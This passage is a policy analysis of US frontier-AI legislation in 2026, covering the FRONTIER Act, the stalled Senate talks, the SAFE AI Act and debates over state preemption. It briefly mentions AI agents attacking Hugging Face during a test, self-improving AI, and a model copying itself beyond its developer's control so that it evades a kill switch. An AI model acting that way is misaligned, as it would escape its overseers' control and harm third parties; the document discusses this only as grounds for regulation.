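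Industry and labor groups also criticized the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House might object too, since it was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Few organized groups on either side wanted the compromise that Trahan and Obernolte had reached.

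On July 23, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan responded by introducing only the part of the draft on frontier AI, as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The full 269-page draft had also included grants for AI education and research, according to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill's four cosponsors were the Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and the Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. No other frontier AI bill in this period had three sponsors from each party.

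The FRONTIER Act set heavier duties for larger developers and kept the aim of one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. Franklin defended it as a targeted bill that dealt with only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This was a sensible argument to make to Republicans, who often object that regulation crushes small firms.

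Subramanyam then tried to add AI containment rules to the bill in response to the attack on Hugging Face, and pushed for a committee session on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then recessed until after the election.

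In October, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that many Democrats still considered the bill a nonstarter because of preemption, and that Democratic leaders particularly resented Trahan for going over their heads.

That complaint about consultation could be mostly about who controls AI policy, since the leaders had a commission working on AI and Trahan had negotiated a major concession without it. But Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, two Democrats who were writing a rival bill, also said they disliked the FRONTIER Act because of preemption. Consulting the leaders first might have softened their reaction, but it probably would not have made them accept the bill.

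In November Trahan released a new version that set a federal minimum and let states go further. It also recognized a new kind of catastrophic risk, from AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte's name was not on it, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

### The Thune and Klobuchar talks

The talks between John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had the best chance of producing a law in 2026, because Thune, as majority leader, decides what the Senate votes on. Cruz also took part. In July the three senators were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl News report. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

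Anthropic, which campaigns for AI regulation, reportedly delayed an AI safety bill. It had a specific reason to worry about the Commerce Department, which had forced it to withdraw two models in June. It was also asking for a stronger disclosure rule, so it was not simply trying to weaken the bill.

On July 30 Klobuchar said she and Thune would advance their bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Early on September 10 it looked as if they might introduce it the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By the next morning, senators were again disagreeing about how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

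US senators were considering imposing a "duty of care" on AI developers and letting the commerce secretary ask them to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The negotiators also debated a role for the federal courts (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The draft bill would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

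It is surprising that Republican leaders were discussing a duty of care, since House Republicans had refused to accept one in the Kids Online Safety Act, partly because it gave officials so much discretion. Thune and Cruz may have found this one easier to accept because it concerned catastrophes rather than speech and came with preemption. A Senate deal would still have had to get past Johnson.

In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), safety groups wary of the deal asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, forming a left-right coalition against the main concession that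 Republican leaders wanted.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had helped stop the 2022 privacy bill because she thought its enforcement was too weak, and she had similar objections to the AI deal. The framework she released in October called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts, which goes well beyond letting a secretary request proof. It did not mention preemption. According to Hashim and Irwin, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute replied that there would be no compromise unless she became "serious about preemption".

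Cantwell was right that a duty of care is worth little if the official in charge never asks for proof, and she had no reason to expect Trump's commerce secretary to ask for it. But Thierer was also right that Republicans had little reason to vote for strict federal oversight that left California's law in place as well.

Trump's posts in mid-September made a deal harder. On the day Trump called the danger a hoax, Thune said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later, Thune said the threats were real and Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune could have been right about Trump, given what Trump had already done to Anthropic, but a majority leader would also say this to keep negotiations going without quarreling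 with the president.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Trump's opposition cannot be the only cause, because the senators were already disagreeing four days before his posts.

### How the midterms changed the Democrats' incentive to settle

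The approaching election gave Democrats another reason not to compromise. Suppose a Democratic senator assigns 20 points to today's state laws, 30 to a federal law that overrides them, and 100 to a strong federal law that leaves them in place. If Republicans are sure to keep Congress, the strong law cannot pass, so the senator should accept the law that overrides state laws and gain 10 points. If the strong law might pass later, waiting is worth 20 points plus 80 times the chance that it does, so waiting is better whenever that chance is above one in eight.

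Many Democrats probably reasoned roughly this way, though without the numbers. Lieu had favored waiting as early as March. By October, when a Democratic victory looked likely, Democrats had begun to worry that Republicans would rush their own bill through between the election and January. Hashim and Irwin reported that several Democrats published proposals that autumn so that the party would have an alternative.

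Democrats then won both chambers in the election. From January they will control the committees and the floor, so no preemption bill can get a vote without their consent. Their committee chairs can also investigate AI companies without Republican votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ed Markey joked on election night about planting "new forests" to supply the paper for subpoenas.

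Yet the victory improved the Democrats' position more than it improved the odds of a strong law, because Trump keeps his veto and Republican senators can still filibuster. In September, a senator might have given Democrats a 70% chance of winning Congress and, if they won, a 20% chance of getting a strong law past Trump. The overall chance would then have been 14%, barely enough to justify waiting. A senator who put the chance of getting the law past Trump at only 10% would have had an overall chance of 7%, and should have taken the deal.

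The calculation also leaves out what could go wrong in the meantime. A law passed in 2029 would not help with a disaster in 2027, and companies' models improved quickly even while the Senate was negotiating. Trahan has made a similar argument to her own party, writing in Transformer that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters want. The risk of delay is the strongest argument for the compromise she tried to make in June.

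State laws may become stronger while Congress waits. In November, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns of AI systems and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. If those proposals pass, the companies will want preemption more. They might then press Republicans to accept federal rules they would not have considered in June, which would make the old bargain better for Democrats.

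### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

The bills that appeared after the election were much stricter. On December 2 Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat.

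All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The bills differ mainly in who tests a model and what happens after the tests. Under the MONITOR Act, independent organizations would do the testing, and a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organizations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

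The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before public release and before internal use. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could stop the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended things that harmed third parties.

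It is also the first of these bills to deal directly with AI that builds its own successors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grew or how much it put into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

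They thought the bill's biggest problem was its slow timeline. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Trump signed the bill in early 2027, its evaluators would not have to start work until the second half of 2028.

Maloy gave moderate reasons for sponsoring an ambitious bill. She said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before releasing powerful systems widely, and that the bill left room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The second point is particularly relevant to a Utah Republican because the White House had opposed Doug Fiefia's AI bill in her state earlier in the year.

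Opponents will probably point out that Public First's Republican committee spent money supporting Maloy. Chris Stewart, who leads the committee, held her seat before her and once employed her as a lawyer. The money may have helped her take the risk, or Stewart may have supported her because he already knew she was sympathetic. Either way, her sponsorship is weak evidence that other House Republicans are ready to follow.

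The table compares the main bills as they stood on December 4, 2026.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main duties | Enforcement | State laws | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework (2023) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Get a license to develop the most capable models | Independent agency, private lawsuits | Not overridden | Outline |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Give the Energy Department information and access for testing | At least $1 million a day | Not overridden | Introduced in the Senate, no floor vote |
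| Great American AI Act draft, then FRONTIER Act (June–July 2026) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Publish risk plans, report incidents, undergo audits | Civil penalties and injunctions in the draft | Overrode laws on AI development, for three years in the draft | Introduced in the House, no floor vote |
| Senate talks (2026) | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), with Cruz (R) | Test for catastrophic risks, report results, take reasonable care | Commerce Department, possibly federal courts | Overridden | Stalled before introduction |
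| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Trahan (D) | Undergo evaluation by independent organizations | Government could block dangerous models | Stronger laws allowed | Released, without Obernolte |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Meet federal standards, admit government evaluators, report incidents | Civil penalties, liability, power to block release | Stronger laws allowed | Discussion draft |
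| MONITOR Act (2026) | Schiff (D) | Get approval before release | Government could block dangerous models | Stronger laws allowed | Proposed in the Senate |

### Does dropping preemption drive Republicans away?

The table suggests that including preemption helps a bill attract Republican sponsors. The original FRONTIER Act had three, and the Senate talks included the majority leader and the chairman of the committee that handles AI. Once Trahan dropped preemption, her bill had no Republican sponsor. The SAFE AI Act has one, and so does Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

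But Trahan made other changes at the same time, so preemption may not be the only reason Obernolte hasn't signed on. The new version deals with self-improving AI and would let the government block models, either of which could worry him. He also has little reason to hurry, since the current Congress is almost over and he can bargain over the next version. A clearer test would be to offer him the new bill with the old preemption clause. If he signed on, the change to that clause would be what had stopped him.

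Preemption also attracts only some Republicans. Rand Paul and Hawley both opposed the moratorium, and in Toscano and Stone's survey preemption put off voters in the most Republican states. A bill with preemption may therefore win over Obernolte and Cruz but lose part of the populist right, along with many Democrats. From January, a bill needs only four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and some of those could be populists. Trump's signature may be harder to get without preemption, because he has repeatedly asked for it.

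Dropping preemption does not strengthen a bill's federal duties, and Trahan's revised bill still has no binding safety standards. But it lets states add their own duties and keeps state attorneys general involved if federal officials lose interest. This protection matters a great deal for a weak federal bill, but less for one as strict as the SAFE AI Act, because few states are likely to go further.

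This leaves some room for a bargain. Democrats could offer to override state laws on frontier models only, and only once strict federal standards were in force. Under the SAFE AI Act's timetable, California's law would stay in effect for the 18 months before most of the federal measures began. Companies would eventually get a single set of rules, and they would have a reason to want the federal standards finished quickly. Cantwell might still refuse, because a later administration could stop enforcing those standards after the state laws were gone. A provision that automatically restored the state laws if that happened would meet part of her objection, but Congress would need a clear way to decide when enforcement had failed.

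### Moran's argument to Republicans

Nathaniel Moran, a conservative from Texas, is trying to win Republican support for AI safeguards on electoral grounds. He argued in Transformer that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. The argument relies only on voters' worries and the party's recent loss of both chambers, so a Republican can accept it without believing that AI could destroy humanity or saying that Trump is wrong about AI.

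Moran and Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is a good example of such a safeguard. Unlike a pause or a license, keeping a working off switch would delay a company's release only slightly, so it is hard to argue that the bill would let China win. The bill also requires something specific, as the Take It Down Act did. Guthrie said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", as did most Republican voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

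The bill is less complete as a safety measure. A shutdown switch works only if someone notices the danger in time, and it may not work on a model that has copied itself to computers its developer does not control. A shutdown rule therefore also needs testing and incident reporting, but Congress has not passed the larger bills that would require them.

Moran's electoral argument has a weakness too, because most Republicans in Congress hold safe seats, and what helps the party win the presidency may not help them in a primary. But presidential candidates cannot rely on safe districts, and those seeking the 2028 Republican nomination will soon have to decide what to say about AI. If one of them adopts Moran's position and does well, other Republicans will be able to support safeguards without waiting for Trump's permission.
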